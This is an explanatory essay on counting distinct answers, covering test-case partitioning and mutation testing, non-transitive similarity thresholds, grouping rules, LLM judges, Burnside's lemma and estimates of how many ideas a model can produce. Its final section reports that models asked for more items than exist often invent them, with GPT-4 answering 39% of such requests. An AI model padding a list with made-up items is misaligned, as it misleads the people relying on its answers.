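Software testers have a more definite purpose than mathematicians comparing proofs. A test case is meant to reveal faults, so a second one is worth having if it could reveal a fault the first would miss.

Testers usually apply this idea through equivalence partitioning. They divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and pick one input from each class. This assumes that if one input in a class fails, the others will too, as Rodriguez, Rossi and Fernandez (2025) state in *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests*. Testers then add boundary values, inputs at the edges of the classes, because faults tend to be more common there. For example, if a programmer writes "less than" instead of "at most", the program gives the wrong answer only at the edge.

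### The triangle program in eight tests

If the triangle program accepts three positive whole numbers and the order of the sides matters, as it did for Myers, there are eight classes.

| Class | Tests |
|---|---|
| scalene | (2,3,4) |
| equilateral | (1,1,1) |
| isosceles, with the unequal side first, in the middle or last | (3,2,2), (2,3,2), (2,2,3) |
| not a triangle, with the side that is too long first, in the middle or last | (3,1,2), (1,3,2), (1,2,3) |

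The eight classes do not overlap, so covering them all takes at least eight tests. These eight also test the boundary at which three lengths stop forming a triangle, where the longest equals the sum of the other two. In the last row, the longest length equals that sum, and in the other five tests it is one less, the closest whole number below it. The ten inputs listed earlier cover only four of the eight classes.

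Boundary values can catch errors that other members of the same classes would miss. If a program wrongly accepts a longest side that equals the sum of the other two sides, it calls (1,2,3) scalene but still correctly rejects (1,2,5). A program that is slightly too strict may accept (3,4,5) but wrongly reject (2,3,4). Each of the other kinds of invalid input mentioned earlier, such as lengths of zero, is a separate class and needs at least one more test.

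Language models often leave out boundary values when they write test cases. Rodriguez and colleagues told the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to use partitions and boundary values, and included an example in the prompt. Even after many revisions of the prompt, the model sometimes chose values from the middle of a partition.

Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and three other models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran successfully, coverage of true and false as inputs averaged above 93%. But the tests included a negative number in only 23.8% of the cases where one was applicable, a null (a missing object) in 34.8% and an empty input in 38.8%. Shi and colleagues count each input position separately, so testing a function with a negative first number does not count as testing it with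 a negative second one. Human testers have long had the same bias towards normal inputs, and the models may have learned it from them.

### New code, new faults and new requirements

A partition depends on the tester's view of which inputs the program should treat alike. A test can also count as different under at least three other working definitions: it runs code that no earlier test ran, it catches a planted fault that no earlier test caught, or it checks a requirement that no earlier test checked.

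Planting faults is called mutation testing. Software makes many copies of the program, each with a small change such as a minus in place of a plus. A test catches a changed copy, or mutant, if it gives different results on the copy and the original. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants caught by at least one test. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them. No procedure can find all such changes, for the reason given earlier about comparing programs.

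*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small input catches a mutant that a larger one misses. The function checks whether a list can be sorted by cutting it in two and swapping the parts, trying each cut in turn. The list [3,4,5,1,2] needs a cut after the third element, and [2,1] needs one after the first. A mutant that skips the cut after the first element still gives the right answer for the longer list but the wrong one for [2,1]. The test on [2,1] runs no new line of code and checks the same requirement, so it differs from the longer list's test only by the mutation standard.

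The table compares this case with two others.

| Earlier test | New test | New code? | New mutant caught? | New requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort [3,4,5,1,2] by one cut | sort [2,1] by one cut | no | yes | no |
| (3,4,5), in a triangle program that never checks for impossible lengths | (1,2,5) | no | no | yes |
| sort [3,4,5,1,2] by one cut | run the function on an empty list without checking the answer | yes | no | no |

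The main limitation of using the code as the standard is that it can't account for missing code. If the programmer forgot the triangle program's check for impossible lengths, there is no line for a test to run and nothing for the mutation software to change. Yet (1,2,5) is the only new test in the table that reveals a real fault. If a program may be incomplete, it is therefore better to count tests by requirement. If it is complete but may contain slips, mutants are a better guide than lines of code, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

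None of these definitions sorts tests into classes, because each depends on what the earlier tests have already done. Suppose test A catches one mutant, B catches another and C catches both. In the order A, B, C, the first two tests each add something, but if C comes first, only C does. Zhu and colleagues also note that choosing the best set of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

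A tester who wants a fixed count can treat two tests as the same if they catch exactly the same mutants. This is an equivalence relation, and it puts A, B and C in three classes. But it counts C as different even when A and B make it unnecessary, so the number of different tests can be larger than the number worth keeping.

### How much do models repeat their tests?

In a pilot study, Zhu and colleagues asked CodeRM-8B, a fairly small model specialised in writing tests, for 20 tests for each problem in HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises. The first five tests typically achieved over 85% of the mutation score of all 20. About 60% of the later checks covered parts of the program where earlier tests had already caught every mutant.

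The 85% figure would be weak evidence of padding on its own, because later tests add less even when tests are independent. If every test independently had a one-in-three chance of catching each mutant, the first five would catch 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, leaving few mutants for the other 15 to catch.

CodeRM-8B still seems to have had many mutants left to catch, though. In the main experiment on the same exercises, its tests caught 45.5% of them, with an average of 7.6 tests per problem. A model that Zhu and colleagues had trained to look for new mutants caught 74.0% with an average of 6.1. The 60% figure is therefore fairly good evidence of padding by CodeRM-8B, but it does not show how often larger or newer models pad.

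In *MultiFileTest*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared eleven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was added later. They measured unique contribution, the part of the code coverage that comes from only one test. The table shows results for four of the models on 20 Python projects.

| Model | Lines covered | Unique contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76% | 17.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 15.10 |
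| OpenAI o1 | 56% | 6.75 |
| CodeGemma | 31% | 2.70 |

Wang and colleagues call the unique contribution low for every model and conclude that the models tend to write repetitive tests. The comparison between o1 and GPT-5-mini supports this best. The older o1 wrote about 36 tests per project and GPT-5-mini about 13, but o1's tests covered only slightly more code and made less than half the unique contribution of GPT-5-mini's.

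The absolute figures are harder to interpret. If two identical tests are the only ones that run a line, neither gets credit for it, although one of them is useful. Tests of different behaviour also share code, such as the lines that start the program. Some scores are low because the set of tests failed to run, and so covered no code, rather than because the tests were repetitive. This happened on 15% to 50% of the Python projects, depending on the model.

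A third way to look for padding is to compare the tests with the requirements. In *LLMCFG-TGen*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) worked from 60 use cases, which describe how people use a system, such as borrowing a library book or cancelling halfway. Doctoral students drew each use case as a graph of steps and found 160 paths from start to finish. If each path is one test, 160 tests are enough. When asked directly for tests in a 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.4 wrote 339, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 333, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 199 and Qwen 3.5 Plus wrote 183.

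Some of the extra tests split a path rather than repeating it, because many of the directly written tests had a single step and several could be needed to cover one path. When the models drew the graph first and then wrote one test per path, the totals were between 159 and 163. Opus 4.6 covered 94.05% of the reference behaviour with its 333 directly written tests and 93.37% with the 161 it wrote from the graph, so the extra 172 tests added only 0.68 percentage points of coverage.

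### When repeated tests are worth keeping

A redundant test does little harm if it takes almost no time to run. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defends some redundancy for this reason. Its HardTests dataset has an average of 39 tests for each competition programming problem, and checking a program takes 5.1 seconds on average. When the tests are used to train a model, this time is negligible compared with the time the model needs to write the program.

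To see how many tests were dispensable, He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the tests for 500 problems. Precision, the share of accepted programs that are actually correct, fell by 5.94% with the HardTests tests but by only 0.63% with the official competition tests. Many of the official tests were therefore redundant, even though they were presumably written to catch wrong programs. The larger fall for HardTests shows that many of its tests were not redundant, but it doesn't show that true copies are useful, because random removal takes out both copies and distinct tests.

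Test cases that look like duplicates can help when the partition is wrong. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a program must decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. The answer is no for every odd number and yes for every even number except 2, since the smallest such sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The obvious partition into odd and even numbers therefore puts 2 in the wrong class. One even number chosen at random has a 2% chance of being 2, and ten different ones have a 20% chance of including it. Testing all fifty takes almost no time and is certain to include 2, though a tester who used boundary values would have tried it straight away.

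Repetition helps much less if the exception is very rare. Another of their examples asks for the sum of the distances from every point in a tree (a branching network) to its root. A program that follows each path to the root separately is fast on most random trees, because their branches are short, but it needs about five billion steps on a chain of 100,000 points. One such chain would expose the slow program, while thousands of random trees would not, because a random tree of that size will practically never be a chain.

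He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o describe flawed programs and write code to generate inputs that would break them. Adding these inputs raised average precision from 64.7% to 79.2% for programs written by the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but only from 76.8% to 79.1% for human-written programs. The added inputs also made the test sets larger, but the chain example suggests that adding more random tests instead would not have raised precision as much.

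This defence of redundancy applies to tests that a machine runs. If a person has to read and maintain them, 39 tests per problem may take far more work than the computing time indicates.

### Many failures, one fault

The same problem arises when testers count the faults they have found. The faulty triangle program described earlier, which never compares the first side with the third, gets (2,3,2) wrong, along with every other isosceles triangle whose unequal side is in the middle. With sides up to 100, that makes 7,400 failing inputs. A tool that reported each one separately would report the same missing comparison 7,400 times.

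Merging reports by symptom can also cause the opposite error, counting two faults as one. Suppose the program also checks only whether the last side is too long, so it accepts (3,1,2) as a triangle. It then wrongly calls both (2,3,2) and (3,1,2) scalene. A rule that merges all inputs wrongly called scalene would treat the missing comparison behind the first result and the missing length check behind the second as the same fault.

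A more useful rule is to merge two reports if one repair fixes both, but the number of faults then depends on which repair is chosen. One programmer might add the missing comparison and the missing length checks as separate repairs, which makes two faults. Another might have the program sort the three sides first. Equal sides are then always next to each other and the longest is always last, so this single change fixes all the reports and the program counts as having one fault.

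## Why does a similarity threshold not give one definite count?

A similarity threshold can settle whether any two ideas are duplicates without settling how many different ideas there are. Suppose someone picks an embedding model and counts two ideas as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. Software can then classify every pair, but "scores at least 0.8 with" is not an equivalence relation, because idea A can score at least 0.8 with B, and B with C, while A and C score lower.

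The relation is reflexive, since every text scores 1 with itself, and symmetric, since the cosine is the same whichever text comes first. But it is not transitive. Two embeddings score 0.8 if the angle between them is about 37°. If A and C are each 37° from B, on opposite sides, they are 74° apart and score only 0.28. In general, if A and B score *t*, and so do B and C, then A and C can score as little as 2*t*² − 1. To guarantee a score of at least 0.8 between A and C, the other two pairs would have to score about 0.95.

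The ancient paradox of the heap has the same form. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. In mathematics, a tolerance relation is one that is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. Items can still be grouped under such a relation by taking the largest possible sets in which every two items are similar, but one item can then belong to several groups.

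### Five ideas that count as one, two or three

Suppose the embeddings of five ideas lie in one plane, at angles of 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° and 120°. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos 30°, or 0.87, and count as duplicates. Ideas two steps apart score cos 60°, or 0.5, and ideas further apart score 0 or less, so these pairs do not count as duplicates.

Here are three reasonable ways to count them:

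- Joining chains: two ideas belong together if a series of duplicates connects them, however long it is.
- Comparing with kept ideas: go through the list and keep an idea if it is unlike every idea kept so far.
- Comparing with all earlier ideas: keep an idea only if it is unlike every idea before it, including the rejected ones.

| Order of the ideas | Joining chains | Comparing with kept ideas | Comparing with all earlier ideas |
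|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 30, 90, 0, 60, 120 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 60, 120, 30, 90 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, both of the rules that go through the list reject 30 because it resembles 0. They give different results at 60, which resembles the rejected 30 but not 0. Someone who compares each idea only with the kept ones keeps 60, and later keeps 120 for the same reason. Someone who compares it with all earlier ideas rejects 60, 90 and 120, because each resembles an idea that was already rejected.

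The five ideas can come in 120 orders, and the count varies with the order even though the ideas, the embeddings and the threshold stay the same. Comparing each idea only with the ideas already kept gives a count of 3 in 56 orders and 2 in the other 64. Comparing each idea with all earlier ideas gives a count of 1 in 16 orders, 2 in 88 and 3 in 16.

### Limits on the count

The counts cannot vary without limit. Call everything that a series of duplicates connects one chain (an idea with no duplicates is a chain of its own). For any list in any order,

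number of chains ≤ count against all earlier ideas ≤ count against kept ideas ≤ size of the largest set of mutually unlike ideas

The first idea to appear in each chain resembles no earlier idea, so even the strictest rule keeps it. An idea unlike all earlier ideas is also unlike the ones that were kept, so comparing only with kept ideas never keeps fewer than the strictest rule does. The ideas kept this way are all unlike one another, so they cannot outnumber the largest set of mutually dissimilar ideas.

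For the five angles, the limits are 1 and 3. The two limits are equal only if every two ideas in the same chain are duplicates of each other, meaning that the relation is transitive on that list. The threshold then gives one definite count, which all three rules produce. Computing both limits is therefore a good test of whether a count at that threshold means anything on its own.

Counting chains is easy even for very large collections, but finding the largest set of mutually unlike ideas is NP-hard, as is choosing the best set of software tests. A computer can quickly check all 1,024 subsets of ten ideas, but it can't check every subset of thousands. For larger collections, the maximum can be estimated by going through the ideas in many random orders, each time keeping only ideas unlike all those already kept, and taking the highest count. This estimate may be below the true maximum but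 never above it.

### Rules behind published counts

Si and colleagues compared each of their model's research ideas with all earlier ones and found that about 5% were not duplicates. By the inequality above, comparing the same ideas in the same order with only the kept ones would have left at least as many. For example, if each of 100 ideas resembles only the ones just before and after it, Si and colleagues' rule counts 1 and the other rule counts 50. Under their rule, rejected ideas can also rule out new ones, so the running total of non-duplicates may level off sooner. The 5% is still good evidence of repetition, because every rejected idea closely resembled an earlier one, but it is weaker evidence of how many different ideas the model had.

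In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues use a trained classifier instead of cosine similarity to decide whether two answers are equivalent, but they still have to turn the pairwise results into groups. They compare each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

The random choice can change the count even when the order is fixed. If the cosine threshold replaces the classifier and the five ideas arrive in the order 0, 30, 60, 90, 120, this procedure gives one group with probability 1/24, two with probability 17/24 and three with probability 1/4.

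The count can also exceed the upper limit. Suppose four ideas arrive in the order 30, 60, 0, 90. The idea at 60 joins the group started by 30. If the procedure then happens to compare 0 with 60, and 90 with 30, neither matches, and each starts a new group. That makes three groups, even though any three of the four ideas include at least two that are similar. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this random variation, but not a rule's general tendency to count high or low.

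In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same classifier to compare models, with 50 answers to each question. They say they follow Zhang and colleagues' procedure exactly, but their algorithm compares each answer with the first member of each group rather than a random one. Their count is the same on every run if the answers are in the same order, and it stays within the upper limit. By this rule, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 27.0 different answers out of 50 on real users' questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 23.7. The comparison is fair in that the same rule was applied to all three models, but the small gap between Claude and Gemini might not hold under a different rule.

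*HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers to questions about images, joins a chain of embeddings into one group if the similarity between each embedding and the next reaches a threshold.

In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024) object to letting a single member decide whether an answer joins a group, because one mistaken match is then enough to admit an irrelevant answer. They average the new answer's scores with all members of a group. The answer starts a new group only if its average score with every existing group is below 0.5/(0.5 + *c*), where *c* is the number of groups so far. This threshold is 0.33 with one group but 0.05 with ten, so an eleventh group is much harder to start than a second.

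In nearly every comparison, Kaur and colleagues predicted a model's wrong answers slightly better than an earlier method that relied on one member. But they also changed how they scored a pair, so the gain may not come from the averaging. A threshold that falls as the count rises also seems a disadvantage for counting ideas.

### Ways to get a definite count

The cleanest remedy is to give each item a key and treat two items as the same if their keys are identical, which is always an equivalence relation. The key can be a canonical form, or a pair of labels such as "students, online event" for a fundraising idea. For the five angles, the keys could be 60° sectors starting at 0°, which group 0 with 30 and 60 with 90, and leave 120 alone. The count is then 3, whatever order the ideas are taken in. However, the borders between sectors are arbitrary, so the ideas at 30° and 60° end up in different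 groups even though they are just as similar as those at 0° and 30°. Someone also has to choose the labels, and any difference the labels leave out isn't counted.

Joining chains needs no labels and gives the same count in every order. It works well when true duplicates differ in irrelevant ways that lower their scores. In *Semantic Similarity-Based Clustering of Findings From Security Testing Tools*, Schneider, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2022) tried to group 1,387 reports from nine tools that had scanned the same web application. One report might describe a problem once and another repeat the description three times, and the difference in length could push their score below the threshold. A report that contained the description twice was similar enough to both, so joining the chain put all three in one group. Lowering the threshold instead merged many unrelated reports.

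This was an observation from early experiments, not a measured comparison. Their own illustration shows the risk. Report 1 resembles reports 2 and 4, and report 2 resembles reports 1, 3 and 5, so all five are grouped together. The example gives a reason for merging 1, 2 and 3, but none for adding 4 and 5.

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from joining chains of matches in six collections of records, where several entries may describe the same person, place or song. In one example, a matcher gives a score of 0.91 to the match between a sushi restaurant in Portland and a record that has only the restaurant's name. It gives 0.88 to the match between that record and a restaurant of the same name in Seattle. Joining the two matches merges the Portland and Seattle restaurants without comparing them directly. A vague idea could link two different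 ideas in the same way. For example, "Offer a discount" resembles both "half price for students" and "a free month for anyone who refers a friend".

The table shows results for four of the collections. In the results before joining chains, each record joined only the group of its best match. Precision is the share of merged pairs that belong together, and F1 also accounts for missed pairs.

| Collection | Precision before joining | F1 before joining | F1 after joining chains | F1 with checked merges |
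|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (bibliography) | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Settlements (geography) | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (5 million records) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Pavani and colleagues conclude that joining chains is safe if precision is above 0.9 and creates huge false groups if it is below 0.5. The settlements are a counterexample to the first claim. Their precision before joining was the highest in the table, but joining chains made the result worse because it linked different places with similar details.

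The last column shows a compromise. Before merging two groups, the software picks up to three representatives from each and compares them across the groups, which gives at most nine pairs. It blocks the merge if any pair doesn't match. This method did nearly as well as joining chains on the collection where chains helped most, and it avoided much of the damage that joining chains did on the other collections.

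Evidence from matching records applies only partly to ideas. "Is the same restaurant as" is transitive, so if record A is matched to B and B to C, but A is not matched to C, at least one of those judgments is wrong. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) uses transitivity to save work, inferring a third match from two others without checking it. *TransClean* (2025) uses it to look for false matches by examining pairs of records that are linked only through other records. With ideas, there may be no error, because each idea in a series can be a trivial variation on the one before while the first and last are plainly different.

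A third remedy is to choose a representative for each group and require every member to resemble it. Wang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale*, did this for 38 million Amazon customers, so that a language model had to write shopping suggestions only for the representatives. Their software splits the customers into rough clusters. It then picks the customer in each cluster who matches the most others, removes that customer and everyone they match, and repeats until nobody is left.

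This rule guarantees that each customer is similar enough to the representative, but not that two customers in one group are similar to each other. At a threshold of 0.7, which Wang and colleagues use in an illustration, two members of the same group can have a similarity slightly below 0. The rule also doesn't fully determine the count. Among the five angles, the ideas at 30°, 60° and 90° tie for the most matches. Starting with 30° or 90° gives two groups and starting with 60° gives three, so the rule also needs a way to break ties.

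The initial split can also change the number of groups, because similar customers who land in different rough clusters can never share a representative. Wang and colleagues say that the split affects only the number of groups and the running time, not the correctness of the result. That is true for their purpose, but for someone counting the different ideas in a list, a different number of groups means a different answer.

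### Requiring every pair to differ

Often the ideas don't need to be grouped. Someone who asked for ten different ideas wants to know whether these ten are different enough, and can require that no two of them have a similarity score of 0.8 or more. This check doesn't depend on the order of the ideas or on similarity being transitive. A list that passes also has a definite count, because each idea is in a group of its own and all three rules give ten.

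The full list of five angles fails the requirement, but 0, 60 and 120 meet it as three different ideas. No selection of four does. Checking a given list is quick, since ten ideas make only 45 pairs, but finding the largest acceptable selection from a big collection is hard.

The main drawback of requiring every pair to differ is that a single error can make a good list fail. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 2% of truly different pairs duplicates, and its errors are independent. A list of ten different ideas then passes all 45 comparisons with probability 0.98⁴⁵, or only about 40%. Rechecking the pairs that fail is therefore better than rejecting the list outright. A failed list also gets no score, so the result doesn't show whether it has one copy or eight. Finding that out requires one of the counting rules.

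### Language models as judges of sameness

Replacing the cosine with a language model does not guarantee transitivity. *VISTA* (2026), a procedure for auditing models that interpret images, asks a small model whether one answer entails another, then asks the reverse. It links the two answers if both replies are "yes", and groups all answers connected by a chain of links. If the model always judged strict logical entailment correctly, this chaining would cause no errors, because mutual entailment is an equivalence relation. In practice, a single wrong pair of replies can merge two groups. The prompt also tells the model to ignore differences in level of detail, so small differences can add up along a chain.

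Most evidence on how consistent such judges are comes from a different task, deciding which of two answers is better. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if it rates A and B as tied and B and C as tied, but prefers one of A and C to the other. This is the same pattern as with the five ideas, except that the judge is comparing quality rather than meaning. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that ties accounted for 85% to 90% of the transitivity violations, and that more capable judges were not always more consistent.

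Even a low overall rate of violations can affect the count. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four models judge summaries of 30 documents and found average violation rates between 0.8% and 4.1%, with the violations concentrated in particular documents. Ten items form 120 sets of three, so if judgments of sameness failed at similar rates, a typical list of ten would contain between one and five inconsistent sets. One inconsistent set is enough to make the count depend on the rule.

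People are not always consistent either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified human judges broke transitivity, especially when the answers were hard to tell apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that even a well-calibrated judge would produce much of the inconsistency on close pairs. The same seems true of judging sameness. A judge who is unsure about borderline pairs will sometimes call neighbours in a chain the same and the ends different, and a better judge would not remove the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how often language models do this when they judge sameness.

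### What to report with a count

A count based on similarity needs at least four pieces of information: the rule, the order, the threshold (with the embedding model or judge it applies to), and how much the count changes when these change. The table shows how much the count changes for the five angles.

| Threshold | Joining chains | Comparing with kept ideas, in any order | Largest set of mutually unlike ideas |
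|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

The limits agree at 0.9, so the count is definite at that threshold. But 0.9 may not be the right threshold, and someone still has to read some pairs near the cut-off to see whether it separates the ideas that matter.

If the answers come from separate requests with the same prompt, their order is arbitrary, so it makes sense to shuffle them many times and report the average count and its range. For a single list, it makes sense to keep the order in which the model wrote the items, because the reader wants to know whether each item adds something to those above it. A full report for the five ideas might read: "Three of the five ideas are different when each is compared, in the order written, with those already kept, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. Other orders give two or three, joining chains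 gives one, and a threshold of 0.9 gives five."

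## What if there are fewer than N different answers?

Defining "different" can show that a request is impossible to meet. The eight queens puzzle asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. It has 92 solutions, but only 12 if rotations and reflections count as the same. Someone who asks a model for 15 solutions that are different under this rule will get either a shorter list or one in which at least three boards repeat others or break the puzzle's rules.

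More generally, if only *S* different answers exist and *N* is larger than *S*, any list of *N* items contains at least *N* − *S* copies or wrong answers. Insisting on *N* items then forces any model, however capable, to repeat answers or make them up. A vague request hides the problem. Finding "15 different solutions" sounds easy when 92 are available, but eight versions of one solution and seven of another would satisfy the request.

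### Counting the supply exactly

A chessboard has eight symmetries: four rotations (including no turn at all) and four reflections. The 92 solutions fall into 12 classes if solutions that differ only by a symmetry count as the same. Eleven classes have eight solutions each, and the twelfth has only four because its solutions look the same after a half turn (11 × 8 + 4 = 92). This smaller class is why dividing 92 by 8 gives 11.5 instead of 12.

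Burnside's lemma counts the different answers when arrangements related by a symmetry are treated as the same. It states that the number of classes equals the average number of arrangements that a symmetry leaves unchanged. The eight queens puzzle has 92 solutions, and the board has eight symmetries, including the one that leaves the board as it is. That one leaves all 92 solutions unchanged, a half turn leaves four unchanged, and the other six leave none, so the number of classes is (92 + 4)/8 = 12.

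A necklace of four beads is small enough to show why this works. If each bead is black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 colourings. A turn by zero places leaves all 16 unchanged. A turn by one or three places leaves only the two single-coloured necklaces unchanged, because every bead must match its neighbour. A turn by two places leaves four unchanged, because only opposite beads must match. Averaging the counts for turns by 0, 1, 2 and 3 places gives (16 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 6 necklaces up to rotation.

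| Necklace | Versions | Turns that leave a version unchanged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| all white | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| one black | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| two black, side by side | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| two black, opposite | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| three black | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| all black | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The product is always 4 because the four turns reach every version of a necklace equally often. For example, if two turns leave a necklace unchanged, then two turns lead to each of its versions, so it has two versions. The sum 16 + 2 + 4 + 2 counts all the ways to pair a necklace with a turn that leaves it unchanged. Each class contributes four such pairs, so dividing by 4 gives the number of classes.

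The number of different answers also depends on how the request defines "different". If swapping black and white makes no difference either, the all-white necklace counts as the same as the all-black one, and the necklace with one black bead counts as the same as the one with three. That leaves four necklaces, too few to meet a request for six.

Burnside's lemma applies only when two answers count as the same because a reversible change, such as turning, reflecting or renaming, converts one into the other. It can't be used to count different plots or product ideas.

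### Estimating the supply from repeats

For ideas, the supply has to be estimated from how often they repeat. If a model draws independently from *S* equally likely ideas, the earlier formula for separate conversations gives the expected number of different ideas after *N* draws as

*S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴺ]

The table gives its values for two cases, each with 200 ideas. In the second, 20 common ideas share 80% of the probability and the other 180 share the remaining 20%.

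| Draws | Different ideas, equally likely | Different ideas, 20 common ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 200 | 127 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 141 |

When some answers are more likely than others, repeats start sooner and the curve of different answers found bends earlier, but it then keeps rising slowly for much longer as rare answers turn up. Stopping at the first bend would miss most of the possible answers.

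Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, ran the calculation backwards to estimate how many ideas people could have. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, release them and see how often they catch the same fish again. If *N* ideas include *u* different ones, the estimated supply *T* is the solution of

*u* = *T* × (1 − e^(−*N*/*T*))

which is nearly the formula above, since (1 − 1/*T*)ᴺ is close to e^(−*N*/*T*) when *T* is large.

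One of Kornish and Ulrich's five data sets had 290 ideas from students for physical products that would sell to college students for under $50. Raters grouped ideas that were "identical or essentially identical", and a pair counted as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw it agreed. Because two ideas could each be identical to a third but not to each other, Kornish and Ulrich repeatedly took out the largest set in which every pair was identical and counted it as one idea. They found 271 different ideas, which gives an estimated supply of 2,115, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333.

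The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same idea. When agreement from 50% of raters was enough to treat two ideas as the same, the 290 ideas included 252 different ones, and the same formula gives a supply of only about 1,000. Kornish and Ulrich also estimated that there are 225 groups of ideas that share a need and 103 broader categories, of which the students had already found 88. A request for 150 ideas in different categories would therefore probably fail, even though a request for 150 different ideas would not.

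The formula also assumes that all ideas are equally likely. Using the observed frequencies instead raised Kornish and Ulrich's five estimates by only 4% to 10%, but the error can be much larger. In the table's unequal case, someone who saw 56 different ideas in 200 draws would estimate that about 58 exist, when the true number is 200.

### The chance that the next answer is new

The Good–Turing rule avoids this assumption. It estimates the chance that the next answer is new as the share of answers that have appeared exactly once. To see why, suppose the collected answers are in random order. The last one is new if it appears nowhere else, and the chance of that is exactly the share of answers that appear once. One more draw changes this chance very little.

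In the unequal case, on average, about 32 of the 200 answers would appear only once, so the rule correctly gives a 16% chance that the next answer is new. The estimate of 58 ideas implies a chance of about 3%. The two methods nearly agree for the students' product ideas. Of the 290 ideas, 247 matched no other, so the rule gives 85%, and the formula with *T* = 2,115 gives 87%.

The rule helps to decide whether to keep asking, but it does not estimate the total number of different answers. A 16% chance of something new could come from a hundred rare ideas or from thousands of even rarer ones. The rule also requires independent draws. In a single list, a model can avoid repeating its earlier items, so nearly all of them may appear only once even when it has almost run out of new answers.

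### The reach of one model and prompt

In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) applied Kornish and Ulrich's formula to GPT-4. They gave it the same product brief the students had received and generated about 1,200 ideas per run. They counted an idea as a repeat if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea was at least 0.8. With a plain prompt, 13.8% of ideas were repeats and the estimated supply of different ideas was about 3,700. Asking the model to list short titles, make them bolder and more different, and then write descriptions reduced repeats to 11.7% and raised the estimate to about 4,700.

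Both estimates are probably too high. The model wrote 30 ideas at a time with all the earlier ones in its context, so it could avoid repeating itself, while the formula assumes it could not. The threshold was also lenient. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam one scored 0.74, so they counted as two ideas, although Meincke and colleagues describe them as almost identical.

The figures 3,700 and 2,115 are also not evidence that GPT-4 had more ideas than the students, because they rest on different definitions of when two ideas count as the same. In the direct comparison, the students' ideas were less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.243 against 0.377 for GPT-4 with the plain prompt.

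As Meincke and colleagues point out, such an estimate covers only the ideas a particular technique can find, not all the ideas that exist. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this gap in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. For each of 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between the two. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. But the distance for the hardest student idea to match fell only from 0.762 to 0.711, so the model may have great difficulty reaching some student ideas.

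Changing the prompt also changes the range of ideas a model produces. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote lists of 100 ideas, 0.757 when each list started from a different random persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and 0.452 when it wrote each idea in a separate session. A run of repeats, or the levelling-off that Si and colleagues observed, is therefore weak evidence that no ideas are left, though it is a good reason to stop using that prompt.

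### Permission to stop

The person asking often doesn't know how many answers exist, so the instruction should allow a shorter list. There is limited evidence on whether models give one when allowed to. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 1,084 requests for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v" (there are none). The example prompt told the model to write "no response" if it could not answer.

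GPT-4 still answered 39% of these requests, and on average 65% of the items in those answers were wrong. The other models answered between 33% and 99% of the requests. So permission does not reliably stop models from making things up, at least not these models, which are now old. Ravichander and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without the permission, so their results do not show how much it helped.

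This permission also didn't cover partial answers. If a request asks for three items and only two exist, the most useful answer is those two and a note that there are no more. *HALoGEN* counts that answer as a failure to abstain and gives it a utility score of zero, the same as three invented items.

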